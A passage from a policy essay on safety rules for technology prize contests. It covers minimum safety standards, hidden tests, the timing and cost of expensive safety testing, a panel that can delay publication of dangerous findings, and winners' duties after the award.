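Judges could set a minimum standard for dangers they can define clearly and award points for safety work that can keep improving. In a surgical contest, for instance, a robot that ignores a stop command would fail outright, while a robot that recognizes more of the situations it can't handle would earn more points. The minimum standard prevents a team from making up for a dangerous failure with speed, and the points give teams a reason to do better than the minimum.

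The Grand Challenges Act would require NSF to publish its success metrics and validation methods. NSF could do that without revealing the test cases, as in the blinded stage of the Homeland Security contest. Entrants would know, for example, that judges were testing for false alarms, but not which samples the judges would use.

Hidden tests need new material for every round and people who can keep it secret. Judges should also examine the winning systems by hand, since bad work can pass automatic tests. Even with these precautions, a test may accurately measure the wrong thing. A sponsor can limit the damage by stating exactly what the test covered, so that buyers do not mistake a pass for general approval.

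### When to run an expensive test

An expensive safety test can drive away entrants or hardly affect them, depending on when they have to pay for it. Suppose a contest has 42 entrants, seven finalists and a first prize of $4 million, as the AI Cyber Challenge did. Suppose also, leaving aside the other prizes, that every team has the same chance of winning and that a safety test costs each team $100,000.

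| | Test at entry | Test before the final |
|---|---|---|
| Teams taking the test | 42 | 7 |
| Expected winnings per team | about $95,000 | about $571,000 |
| Expected winnings minus the test | about −$5,000 | about $471,000 |
| Total cost of testing | $4.2 million | $700,000 |

A team that cares only about money would not enter if it had to pay for the test at the start, even if building its system cost nothing, but it would willingly pay once it reached the final. The break-even point is 40 entrants, because $4 million divided by 40 is $100,000.

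Teams also think ahead when they decide whether to enter. With a late test, a new entrant has a one-in-six chance of reaching the final and having to pay, so the test adds only about $16,700 to its expected costs:

$100,000 × 7/42 ≈ $16,700

That leaves about $78,600 of expected winnings to cover everything else. A team that could build its entry for $60,000 would still take part, but not if the test came first.

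The actual AI Cyber Challenge was more generous, with $2 million for each of the seven semifinal winners and $8.5 million in the final, or $22.5 million in all. If the 42 teams had had equal odds, each could have expected about $536,000, and a test costing $100,000 at entry would probably not have deterred many of them. But odds are never equal, and an early test mostly drives away teams that know they are unlikely to win, including the unknown newcomers whom prizes are supposed to attract.

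If a sponsor tests only the finalists, the 35 teams eliminated earlier could still sell or publish untested systems. The sponsor should therefore require every team to take cheap precautions from the start, such as running attack code on an isolated computer, and save the expensive test for the finalists. It should announce that test on the first day, because a team that learns of it just before the final may not have time to make its system safe.

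The sponsor could also pay for the finalists' tests. For the AI Cyber Challenge, this would have cost $700,000, less than 3 percent of the total prize money.

### Release terms

For most contests, publication is a sensible default. But a rule with no exceptions could force a winner to publish something like the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026. A sponsor could handle both cases with a term such as this:

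> Each finalist publishes its code, methods and model weights within 90 days of the award. The finalist or the sponsor may ask the release panel, whose members these rules name, to delay publication of any part that would help someone attack people or systems in use. The panel decides within 14 days and gives its reasons in writing. Publication waits for the decision. A delay lasts up to 180 days, and the panel must vote again to renew it. The sponsor pays the prize on time whether or not the panel orders a delay.

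The last sentence avoids the problem with the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize's terms, which would require a careful winner to give up the money. Renewal matters because 180 days may be enough time to patch software but far too little to replace an encryption method. Since the panel can delay one part at a time, a team could publish its patching tool while holding back the proofs of unpatched flaws.

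The choice of panel members matters as much as the wording. The panel should include someone who maintains affected systems, someone who understands how attackers work and someone with no stake in the contest. No member should work for an agency that could use the finding for spying or attacks. The Tianfu Cup showed the danger of a state getting flaws before the people who could repair them, and a safety panel with the wrong members could create the same danger. Members should share details only with people who need them for a repair.

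A panel would cost money and slow down defenders it doesn't inform. It might also delay too much, since its members would take the blame for a harmful publication but hardly anyone would notice the harm from an unnecessary delay. Requiring the panel to vote again would partly remedy this. A more basic weakness is that the panel can't control anyone outside the contest. If another researcher publishes the same finding, the panel should end the delay at once so that defenders have the full details too.

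Model weights need the most caution because nobody can withdraw them after publication. Before a finalist releases weights, the sponsor should test the model for dangerous abilities outside the contest's subject. Even a careful test can miss an ability that more training later brings out.

### Duties after the award

A sponsor loses most of its influence over the winner once it pays the prize, so it could hold back part of the money. With a $4 million first prize, it might pay $3.2 million when it makes the award and the other $800,000 a year later, if the winner has fixed serious faults, followed any conditions on use and reported accidents.

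A sponsor could borrow deadlines for those reports from the June discussion draft. The draft would give developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over it, and 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A contest could hold its winners to the same deadlines, whatever their revenue. The sponsor should publish what it learns without naming the team, unless the public needs the name to stay safe.

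Holding money back is hard on a small company that needs it to pay its engineers. It also does little to deter a winner with a valuable product. If breaking a use condition would bring in $5 million, losing $800,000 won't prevent it. A follow-on contract gives the sponsor much more leverage, particularly in a contest like the Pentagon's drone swarm prize, where the sponsor may also be the main customer. The sponsor could offer losing finalists a small payment after a year if they comply.

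These duties are the most likely to be neglected, because by the time an accident happens, the contest's staff may have moved to other jobs and the budget may have run out. The rules should name the office that will receive reports and set aside money for it before the contest starts.
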